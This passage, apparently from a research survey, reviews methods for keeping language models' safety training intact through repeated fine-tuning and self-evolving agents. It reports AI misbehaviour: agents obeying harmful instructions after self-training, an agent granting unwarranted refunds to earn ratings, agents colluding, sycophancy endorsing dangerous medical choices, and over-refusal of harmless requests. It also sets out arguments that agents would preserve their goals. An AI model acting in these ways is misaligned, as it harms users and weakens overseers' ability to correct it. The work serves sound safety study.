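| 10% | 76.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 55.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 84.8 | 59.9 | 7.1 | 4.8 |

Learning without Forgetting collapsed when a fifth of the data was harmful. Its matching term uses the customer's examples, so on a harmful request, the matching term keeps the model's internal state close to that of a model that refused, while the rest of the loss trains it to comply.

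The method's result with 10% harmful data may also be unreliable. The reported attack success rates for clean data and for 10% harmful data match to the decimal on all three tasks, which suggests that someone copied one set of figures into the wrong table. The method's low over-refusal rate of 3.0% was also measured with 10% harmful data, so it needs confirming too.

With A-GEM, the attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 16.6% on maths when a tenth of the data was harmful. A-GEM blocks updates that conflict with the stored refusals but, unlike replay, doesn't push the model back towards refusing.

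Dark Experience Replay preserved safety training best as the share of harmful data grew. Attack success was 3.5% even with 10% harmful data and 50 stored examples instead of 250. The method also reduced attack success on two other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B, with little or no loss in maths performance.

Models protected by the method refused 14.4% of harmless prompts after fine-tuning on maths and 16.1% after fine-tuning on code, compared with about 1% for unprotected models. But Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only after fine-tuning, so the method may have preserved some of it from the original safety training rather than caused it.

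### Training on refusals or matching the original model

Safety examples can be used for supervised replay, which trains the model to write a supplied answer, or for output matching. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the two separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct first on code completion, then on German summarization, and then on science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the replay runs added the same 500 safety examples to each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were similar-looking but harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

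The table gives results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The over-refusal rates come from a difficult set of harmless requests.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
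| Output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay made Mistral far safer than it was originally, but the model then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Output matching kept both models close to their original behavior, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones.

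Llama's over-refusal rate started so high that it had little room to rise. On an easier set of harmless requests, the rate started at 4.8%. It rose to 24.9% with supervised replay, fell slightly to 4.5% with output matching, and rose to 10.5% with both.

Dark Experience Replay is a form of output matching, so its results depend on the starting model. This probably explains why it looked so much stronger in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, where the starting model had just learned to refuse harmful requests and staying close to it kept attack success low. The same technique can't make Mistral refuse harmful requests, because Mistral didn't refuse them to begin with.

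The mix of safety examples also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on Mistral in two task orders, with both signals on. Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the three new tasks were similar with and without replay, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the over-refusal.

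### Where to get the safety examples

Most developers who release a model don't release its safety data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had four models generate substitute data. Each model wrote safety-related requests and answered them, and a separate safety classifier flagged unsafe answers to be replaced with refusals. These examples made up 10% of the data in each fine-tuning run.

Averaged over five fine-tuning tasks, 6.28% of Llama 3's responses to harmful or adversarial prompts were harmful without replay, compared with 0.58% with replay. Most of the improvement depended on correcting the unsafe answers. Replay with those answers left in gave a rate of 5.99%, and replay with them removed gave 4.99%.

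OLMo 2 was the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public. The rate was 0.60% with replay of that data, 0.50% with replay of self-generated examples, and 0.95% with no replay, so the self-generated examples were a good substitute for the original data.

Replaying a public safety dataset can make a model less safe. Replaying BeaverTails, a well-known set of safety-related questions and answers, raised Llama 3's rate from 6.28% to 31.60% and OLMo 2's from 0.95% to 14.01%. BeaverTails includes harmful answers, and Alssum and colleagues used its dangerous subset as the harmful data in their experiments. Anyone who replays such a dataset has to check the answers as well as the requests.

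Adding more safety data can also backfire. When Fang and colleagues raised its share of the training data from 10% to 30% during maths training, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that too much added data makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap because training on corrected refusals is supervised replay.

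### Protection without safety examples

Bach and colleagues tested methods for developers who have no safety data. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Their own method changes only the training data. It drops examples with unusually high or low loss, then keeps about a fifth of each batch, choosing the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size.

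This table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages of training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Selection of medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

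Bach and colleagues write that EWC "notably worsens safety" on Llama, but their figures show a slight improvement, from 44.2% to 40.2%. EWC scored worse on a second set of harmful requests, at 31.0% compared with 27.8%, but the standard deviations were 6.7 and 3.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. On this evidence, EWC helped Qwen2.5 considerably and made little difference to Llama.

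The KL penalty covered only harmless examples and hardly helped any of the models. Learning without Forgetting also covered only harmless examples, but it still protected LLaMA2-7B. This may be because matching an internal state restricts a model more tightly than matching its predictions, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Selecting examples with medium gradients gave the lowest attack success on all three models, except for selecting those with the smallest. Part of the gain came from training on less data, since random selection achieved nearly half of it on Llama and Qwen3 and about a fifth on Qwen2.5. The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, which conflicted with the models' tendency to give long answers. Training only on the examples with the smallest gradients reduced attack success further, to between 3.0%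 and 13.3%, but lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The selection method takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while O-LoRA takes only 3% longer. O-LoRA lowered the average task score on Qwen2.5 from 59.1% to 55.7% but raised it on the other two models. All the training data in these experiments was harmless, and the researchers did not measure over-refusal.

### SafeAnchor

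Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combine several kinds of protection. Their method starts with 500 safety examples and uses the Fisher information to find the directions in which changes to the LoRA weights would affect the model's answers most. In each layer, about eight directions accounted for 90% of this sensitivity. If the columns of $V$ are those directions and $g$ is the new task's gradient, training uses

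$$\tilde{g} = g - V V^\top g$$

which removes the part of the gradient that lies along them. If the only sensitive direction were (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

The method relaxes this rule in layers where safety matters less and adds a KL penalty on the safety examples. After each task, it tests the model on 200 separate harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its original value, it runs a short round of replay. It then recalculates the directions before the next task.

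The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. Their safety score (higher is better) is the average of the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for absence of bias, so it isn't comparable with an attack success rate.

| Method | Safety score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
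| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Removing the sensitive part of the gradient produced most of the safety gain. In its strict form, this step alone raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6, but the task score fell to 58.3. Relaxing the rule recovered much of that loss and, oddly, raised the safety score to 82.4. The KL penalty and the monitoring together added 2.8 points. After two further tasks, finance and science, the full method scored 81.6, compared with 24.9 for the unprotected model.

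The size of this advantage is uncertain. The 10% mixture drew on BeaverTails, the dataset that made models less safe in Fang and colleagues' experiments, so a replay baseline with better data might have scored higher. The starting score is also hard to explain. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, an average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74.2%, while the models in Bach and colleagues' study scored around 40% on a test of the same name. Different scoring rules could explain the gap. Guo, Wu and Yiu also did not test over-refusal.

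### The order of the tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral and Llama on three tasks in all six possible orders. Without replay, every order made both models less safe. The final attack success rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. The two highest rates for each model came from orders that ended with science questions.

The effect of a task depended on what the model had learned before it. Training on science questions raised the attack success rate against Llama only from 5.8% to 10.4% when it came first, but when it came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. Some later tasks undid part of the damage. In one task order, training on code lowered Mistral's rate from 72.9% to 57.9%.

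Replay with both signals made the order matter much less. The final rate then ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama.

Bach and colleagues found that task order also had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B. With the KL penalty, average attack success was 43.6% when maths came before medical questions and 11.0% when the two were swapped. This change was larger than the difference between most of the methods. But selecting medium gradients still ranked first and O-LoRA second in all three orders they tested.

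By contrast, the final safety scores of unprotected models in Guo, Wu and Yiu's study stayed between 40.5 and 44.9 across six task orders. The study used different tasks and a different safety score, so it doesn't rule out large order effects elsewhere. A result from a single order is weak evidence about a method, and a developer who knows the planned order should test the method on that order.

### Why the refusal direction is a poor proxy for safety

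It would be convenient to check safety by looking inside the model instead of running thousands of prompts. Earlier research found a single direction in models' internal activity that seemed to control refusal. One finds it by subtracting the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the refusal direction from the activations of 13 models nearly eliminated their refusals. A developer might therefore hope that a fine-tuned model is safe as long as its refusal direction still matches the original model's.

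Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the results for Mistral.

| Training | Similarity to original direction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| Output matching | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% |

The direction moved about equally far in the least safe model and the safest one. Output matching left the direction almost unchanged and attack success near its original level. Similarity to the original direction therefore measures how much the model has changed, but not whether the change made it safer.

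The direction can also stop controlling refusal. After output matching, removing Llama's refusal direction eliminated 71% of its refusals on 60 harmful prompts. After supervised replay, removing the new model's own direction eliminated only 6%. The new model's refusals may depend on several directions, or on one in a layer the researchers didn't examine. In either case, a monitor that tracked the original direction would miss what controls the new model's refusals.

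### Values other than refusal

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of values. They pretrained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. For some models, they added short first-person comments, written to reflect the values in a constitution, to about a tenth of the documents. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some of these models and only near the end for others. All the models then received the same instruction and safety training.

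The researchers tested whether the values would last by training each model further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early exposure to the comments gave no clear protection. The models also became worse at choosing answers that fit the constitution and at avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas, but those exposed to the comments from the start still did better than the others on both tests.

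Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original training, 5% as many as the chemistry examples, brought attack success back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on the value tests. This is encouraging for replay because the benefit extended beyond refusal. However, the value tests measured which listed option a model assigned the highest probability, not what it would do over a long task.

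The same study gives a reason not to treat refusal as a measure of a model's values in general. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, every model became vulnerable to harmful requests. But the models trained on the comments from the start still did best on the value tests, although their scores fell.

Refusal in models of this size is a narrow proxy for goals. It is a response to a recognizable kind of request, and a few words are often enough to show it. A goal would have to guide choices in many unfamiliar situations, including ones where no single answer reveals it. A method that fails to preserve refusal is a poor candidate for preserving goals, but preserving refusal is only weak evidence that a method could preserve goals too.

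### Matching the method to the situation

A developer who is satisfied with the original model's behaviour and has suitable prompts should start with output matching on harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. If the original model complies with harmful requests too often, supervised replay can correct this, but the developer then has to monitor closely for over-refusal. A customer who can upload training data but can't change the training procedure can only use supervised replay or choose different data.

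In the table, "AS" stands for attack success rate. The studies used different models and tests, so the figures show how each method performed in its own study but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Data, storage and access needed | What it kept | What it cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay | Safety requests with good answers; a small text file; control of the training data | Mistral's AS 1.0%, originally 52.1% | Over-refusal rose from 13.0% to 66.4% | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
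| Output matching on safety prompts | The same texts; stored logits or a frozen copy of the model; control of the loss | Llama's AS 4.9%, originally 5.8% | Kept the original model's faults, including 72.4% over-refusal | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Self-generated replay with corrections | No outside data; a safety classifier; ability to sample from the model | Llama 3's harmful responses 0.58%, unprotected 6.28% | Small changes in most task scores; over-refusal unknown | Fang and colleagues |
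| Learning without Forgetting | Only the new data; a frozen copy or stored internal states; control of the loss | AS after maths 2.7%, unprotected 66.0% | Maths score fell from 24.8% to 20.4%; failed with 20% harmful data | Alssum and colleagues |
| EWC | Old examples once, before training; two extra numbers per protected weight; control of the loss | AS after maths 44.8%, unprotected 66.0% | Code score fell from 20.7% to 8.5% | Alssum and colleagues |
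| MagMax merging | No stored examples; the base, safety-trained and fine-tuned weights | AS after maths 16.0%, unprotected 66.0% | Code score fell from 20.7% to 14.6% | Alssum and colleagues |
| O-LoRA | No old data; all earlier adapters; control of the loss | Llama's AS 23.3%, unprotected 44.2% | Task average on Qwen2.5 fell from 59.1% to 55.7%; over-refusal unknown | Bach and colleagues |
| Selection of medium gradients | Only the new data; a gradient for each candidate example | Llama's AS 18.3%, unprotected 44.2% | 1.5 times the training time; over-refusal unknown | Bach and colleagues |
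| SafeAnchor | 500 safety examples and 200 test prompts; stored directions for each layer; control of the gradients | Composite safety score 85.2, originally 91.4 | Task score 1.3 points below unprotected training; over-refusal unknown | Guo, Wu and Yiu |

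## Repeating the procedure over many rounds of training

A method that loses almost nothing in one round of training can still lose a lot over fifty. If a model keeps a share $r$ of some behaviour in each round, it keeps $r^n$ of it after $n$ rounds:

| Kept per round | After 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

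To keep 95% of the earlier training after 50 rounds, a developer can lose only about 0.1% per round, which is too little for a test with a few hundred prompts to detect.

### When losses don't compound steadily

The formula assumes that every round removes the same share of what remains. Losses can instead level off, for example if only part of the behaviour depends on weights that the new training changes. If a fifth of the behaviour depends on those weights and 99% of that fifth survives each round, 92% of the whole remains after 50 rounds. Losses can also reverse, as when training on code partly restored Mistral's refusals after earlier tasks had weakened them.

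The formula can also underestimate the damage. Near a minimum of the old loss, damage grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. If every round moves them equally far in the same direction, the damage after $n$ rounds is $n^2$ times the damage after the first. Damage of 0.01% in the first round would then become 25% after 50 rounds, whereas steady compounding predicts 0.5%. Low damage in the first few rounds is therefore weak evidence that later rounds will do little damage.

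### Anchoring to the previous model or the first

A developer has to decide whether the anchor should move between rounds. Suppose the weights may move at most 0.1 from the anchor in each round. If the anchor is always the previous model, the weights could end up 10 away from the original after 100 rounds if every step went in the same direction. If the steps went in random directions, the weights would typically end up about 1 away, because the steps would partly cancel and the distance would grow only with the square root of the number of rounds. If the anchor is always the original model, the distance never exceeds 0.1.

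A series of unrelated tasks is probably closer to the random case, while repeated training toward the same goal, such as making an assistant a little more agreeable every month, is closer to the straight line.

Output matching also lets small changes accumulate when each model is matched only to the one before. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. If each round shifts the centre by 0.1 standard deviations, the divergence between successive models is only 0.005, so they are almost indistinguishable. After a hundred such shifts in the same direction, the divergence from the original is 50.

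A moving anchor weakens a penalty in a similar way, although a penalty pulls on the weights rather than setting a hard limit. Suppose a weight starts at 1, the new task works best at 3, and the task's loss is half the squared distance from 3. With a penalty of strength 4, the first round ends with the weight at (3 + 4 × 1)/5 = 1.4. If each later round repeats the task with the anchor moved to the weight's latest value, the weight reaches 1.72 after the second round and 2.79 after the tenth, so the penalty only delays the change. If the anchor stays at 1, the weight stays at 1.4 however many rounds follow.

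The fixed anchor also holds the weight at 1.4 even when the developer wants it to reach 3, for instance to correct a fault in the original model. As a compromise, a developer could use different anchors for different behaviour, training the new model to match the original model's outputs on harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and the previous model's outputs on everything else.

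A third choice is to restart every round from the original model and train it on all the new data collected so far. Each finished model is then a single training run away from the original. However, that run gets longer every time and may overwrite more of the earlier training, so it still needs replay or a penalty. The total amount of training also grows faster. If every round adds the same amount of data, 100 rounds require 5,050 times as much training as the first round, instead of 100 times as much. Restarting from the original model and training only on the latest data would avoid this increase but lose what the model learned in earlier rounds.

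### Less room for new learning

Protecting every earlier task leaves less freedom to learn the next one. Building on a calculation from the original EWC paper, Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) derive in *NORACL* how quickly this freedom shrinks under EWC in a simple network. Each task is to associate one random pattern with an output $y$. A fixed random layer turns the pattern into a list $x$ of $M$ numbers whose squares add up to about 1, and training adjusts only the output weights $W$.

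The Fisher information for one task is about $1/M$ for every weight, so after $t$ tasks the importances add up to $t/M$. The loss on the next task is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2}(Wx - y)^2 + \frac{t}{2M} \lVert W - W_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives the share of the initial error that training removes:

$$\frac{Wx - W_{\text{old}}\,x}{y - W_{\text{old}}\,x} = \frac{1}{1 + t/M}$$

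With $M = 100$, training removes 91% of the error after 10 earlier tasks, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Once $t$ is much larger than $M$, this share falls roughly as $1/t$. A network ten times as wide can train on ten times as many tasks before the share drops to the same level.

The formula depends on adding up the importances without decay. In their experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues instead used a running average of 90% of the old value and 10% of the new one. In the derivation's setting, such an average would stop growing and the share would level off, but older tasks would be less protected. The experiments therefore test the general idea rather than the formula itself.

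The NORACL method adds neurons during training. It enlarges a layer when the layer's neurons already produce largely independent signals and the current task relies heavily on most of the layer's weights. A new neuron's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's outputs. EWC's importance values for the neuron's weights also start at zero, so EWC doesn't restrict changes to them at first.

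The researchers trained small networks on 50 shuffled versions of the MNIST digits. The growing network, NORACL, started with 32 neurons in each of two layers and averaged about 48% accuracy across all the tasks. It beat two fixed networks, one with NORACL's starting size and one with its largest final size of 75 and 32 neurons. This suggests that new neurons are more useful than ones already partly used for earlier tasks. But the researchers acknowledge that a large fixed network would probably have beaten all three.

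A network's remaining freedom was measured by adding up $1/(1 + \lambda F_i)$ over its weights, where $F_i$ is a weight's average importance. An unrestrained weight counts as 1, and a weight with $\lambda F_i = 9$ counts as 0.1. Over 100 tasks, this total fell steadily in every fixed network, and a larger starting size only delayed the fall. In a shorter test with five pairs of photograph classes, fixed networks with 82,000 and 1.5 million weights both reached about 85% accuracy. Whether size matters therefore depends on the number of rounds and the similarity of the tasks. None of these networks was a language model.

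Networks can also become worse at learning even when no penalty restrains them, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that deep networks trained in the ordinary way on long sequences of tasks gradually came to learn no better than shallow ones. One possible cause is that many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes a neuron's input negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, and further training on those examples can't reactivate it.

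Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small share of little-used neurons to random values. This could weaken refusals that a developer wants to preserve, because a neuron that ordinary requests rarely activate might still help the model refuse harmful ones. Tests of forgetting don't detect loss of plasticity, so over a long series of rounds, developers also need to measure new learning in each round, using a metric such as intransigence.

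### Training on a model's own outputs

Restarting from the original weights removes accumulated weight changes, but the training data can still carry a trait from one model to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow stronger when models learn repeatedly from their predecessors' outputs. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.)

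Each experiment began with a model trained on a small set of examples of one of seven traits. These included sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, bad financial advice, a superstitious optimism labelled "lucky" and a mystical, effusive tone labelled "bliss". This seeded model answered open-ended questions about everyday dilemmas, the next model was trained on those answers, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored every model from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, using 12 questions per trait. A trait counted as amplified if any model from the fourth cycle onward scored at least 15 points higher on it than the seeded model.

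In the supervised experiments, each cycle normally restarted from the original model, so only the generated answers carried over from one cycle to the next. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough examples, the bliss trait persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing, so restarting didn't remove a trait that the data still contained.

Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes in setup. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When a range of configurations was repeated with new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 runs that also retrained the seeded model. Training on free-form documents instead of answers amplified a trait in 12 of 270 runs.

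The exception was direct preference optimization (DPO), the kind of alignment training that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response, compared with the reference.

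In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the previous model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates users always liking the newest model best. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, the lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and bad financial advice hardly grew at all. The traits grew across a wide range of settings, unlike in the supervised experiments.

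When each cycle restarted from the original model, amplification mostly disappeared. It occurred in only one configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

The difference probably comes from what each kind of training rewards. A model trained to imitate its predecessor has nothing more to learn once it matches that predecessor, but preference training can always push the preferred and rejected responses further apart. The strength of this push is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is 0.5 when the margin $m$ is zero. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 20, it falls to 0.12. In the continuing runs, every cycle used its starting model as the reference, which reset the margin to zero and restored the push to its initial strength.

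A reference fixed at the original model would have kept the margin accumulated over earlier rounds and weakened later updates. But Roe and colleagues changed the starting point and the reference together, so their results don't show whether a fixed reference would have been enough. They recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. A developer who can't restart from the original model could try a fixed reference and check whether the trait still grows.

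Amplified models often broke down, which the researchers see as a natural defence. Lucky models produced strings of emojis, and hopeless ones repeated apologies. However, some sycophantic models remained fluent while praising plans to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. Models also mostly kept high coherence scores through repeated DPO, although their sentences became much shorter. Developers therefore can't count on a breakdown to reveal the problem.

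All these experiments used small datasets and single exchanges, and the DPO results come from one model with 4 billion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that training on generated text does not always amplify a trait, but weak evidence about commercial developers' much larger training runs.

Training on generated text can also cause model collapse, a loss of quality and diversity over repeated rounds. Random sampling alone can start it. If each model copies the frequencies of $n$ answers sampled from its predecessor, an answer missing from one sample can never return. In this case, diversity, measured as the probability that two random answers differ, is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/n$ in each round. With 100 samples per round, 61% of the original diversity is left after 50 rounds. Neural networks generalize from their data and don't copy frequencies exactly, so the real rate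 may be different.

Roe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which mixing real data with generated data prevented collapse. In the example, including real answers could reintroduce an answer that had been lost. Self-generated replay could also lead to collapse if each round samples from the latest model instead of a frozen copy of the original.

### Agents that retrain their own weights

A self-evolving agent is a language model that carries out tasks and then changes itself in response to the results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined changes to the model's weights separately from changes to its memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

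The researchers tested the effect of weight changes on models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model generates coding problems, solves them and learns from the results of running the code. All four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 or 14 billion weights, responded less safely to harmful requests after this training, although the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also trained two of the smaller models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, more like steady compounding than a sudden break.

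Some of the starting models were base models, which have not had alignment training, so the decline isn't simply a loss of trained refusals. It also resembles the damage from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and letting the agent choose its own problems may not have caused it.

A clearer example of lost behaviour is SEAgent, a computer-use agent that trained on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. After this training, it began carrying out harmful instructions, which it had previously refused, and stopped avoiding phishing sites. A Llama model with 70 billion weights also became less safe after training on planning tasks in generated environments.

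Safety training afterwards repaired little of the damage. It raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested whether a penalty could protect an agent's skills during self-training. Two models, with 0.6 and 3 billion weights, answered medical exam questions and were trained with LoRA on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, first in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. An EWC-style penalty, anchored to the model from the previous stage, raised final accuracy in all six comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The smaller model's anatomy accuracy, for example, was 30.5% with the penalty and 29.4% without it.

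Yu and colleagues also prove an approximate limit on the damage that one round can do:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \lesssim \frac{c}{2\lambda^2} \, g^\top M^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss, $M$ is the matrix of importances in the penalty, and $c$ measures how far $M$ might understate the old tasks' curvature. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the limit to a quarter. The proof assumes the round starts at a local optimum for all the earlier tasks. A round of new training usually moves the model off that optimum, so the proof puts no limit on the total damage over many rounds. Three stages are also too few to show how the damage accumulates.

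### Changes to memory, tools and workflow

An agent's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay fixed, because the notes it stores become part of later prompts. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights spent three rounds solving software problems and saving summaries of useful strategies. With those summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

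The decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved stably until shortly before round 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses jumped. A smooth formula fitted to the first 50 rounds would not have predicted this jump.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the effect came from the content of the memories or only from the longer prompt. Their agents stored lessons from harmless web tasks, then received harmful requests with either those lessons or extra instructions of the same length in the prompt. This table gives the attack success rate.

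| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer prompt, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Only the memories made a substantial difference. The researchers read through cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that most of the memories described how to complete a task, which encouraged the agents to act. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe. Adding memories of refusals reduced the damage but made the agents refuse more harmless requests, as supervised replay of refusals can also do.

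Zhao and colleagues tested seven models every 20 steps in a simulated household. Attack success rose early and then stayed high. But safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps, so a curve that seems to have levelled off may not have reached its limit.

Memories can erode useful habits as well as refusals. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to use a coding tool on difficult maths problems. They then let it solve up to five easy problems, where skipping the tool earned a higher reward, and kept that history in its prompt. After five easy problems, the version trained with GRPO used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The model without the tool training lost less accuracy, falling from 54.8% to 50.3%.

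Their group experiments gave more mixed results. Eight agents chose whether to collude, which paid off only if enough of them joined. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds despite training against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero. In a separate bargaining game, agents trained with DPO to follow their assigned roles kept violations low for all six rounds, while violations rose among agents built on the untrained model. Han and colleagues conclude that current alignment training offers only limited protection, although it worked well in the bargaining game.

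Changes to tools and workflow can make an agent less safe even when each change looks harmless. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 iterations. The workflow it selected made three attempts at each task and combined them, often favoring the most detailed. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In another test, agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it for a second, where it could cause a security problem. They acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. That test covered only two tasks in a row, so it shows careless reuse rather than gradual drift.

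Penalties on weight change can't prevent any of this, because the weights don't change. But a developer can apply the same idea to whatever the agent does change. Yu and colleagues, for example, gave a workflow optimizer a description of the original workflow's goals, output rules and safeguards against known failures. After adapting to complex customer-service tasks, the agents still solved 52.8% of simple ones with the description, compared with 41.8% without it. They also did better on the complex tasks (33.4% compared with 23.9%). The researchers also merged similar entries in a library of stored skills and protected useful old ones from deletion, which raised scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

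Changes to an agent's memory and workflow are easier to undo than changes to its weights. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change, testing it before it takes effect and keeping earlier versions to return to. Deleting a harmful memory removes its influence on later prompts. However, if the agent has already trained on conversations that the memory shaped, the harmful behavior may also be in its weights, and deleting the memory would not remove it from them.

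## Whether an agent that retrains itself could keep its goals stable

In most of the experiments described so far, developers chose what to protect. An agent that ran its own training would need both a reason to protect its goals and a way to do so.

### Why an agent might preserve its goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it, so a change of goal usually counts as a loss by the agent's present standards. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives a mathematical version of this argument for agents with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by desirability. It shows that under some common assumptions, such agents will not choose to change that function.

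Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates a change. They modelled agents that can rewrite their own utility function at any step. Each agent adds up its expected future utility, giving later steps less weight.

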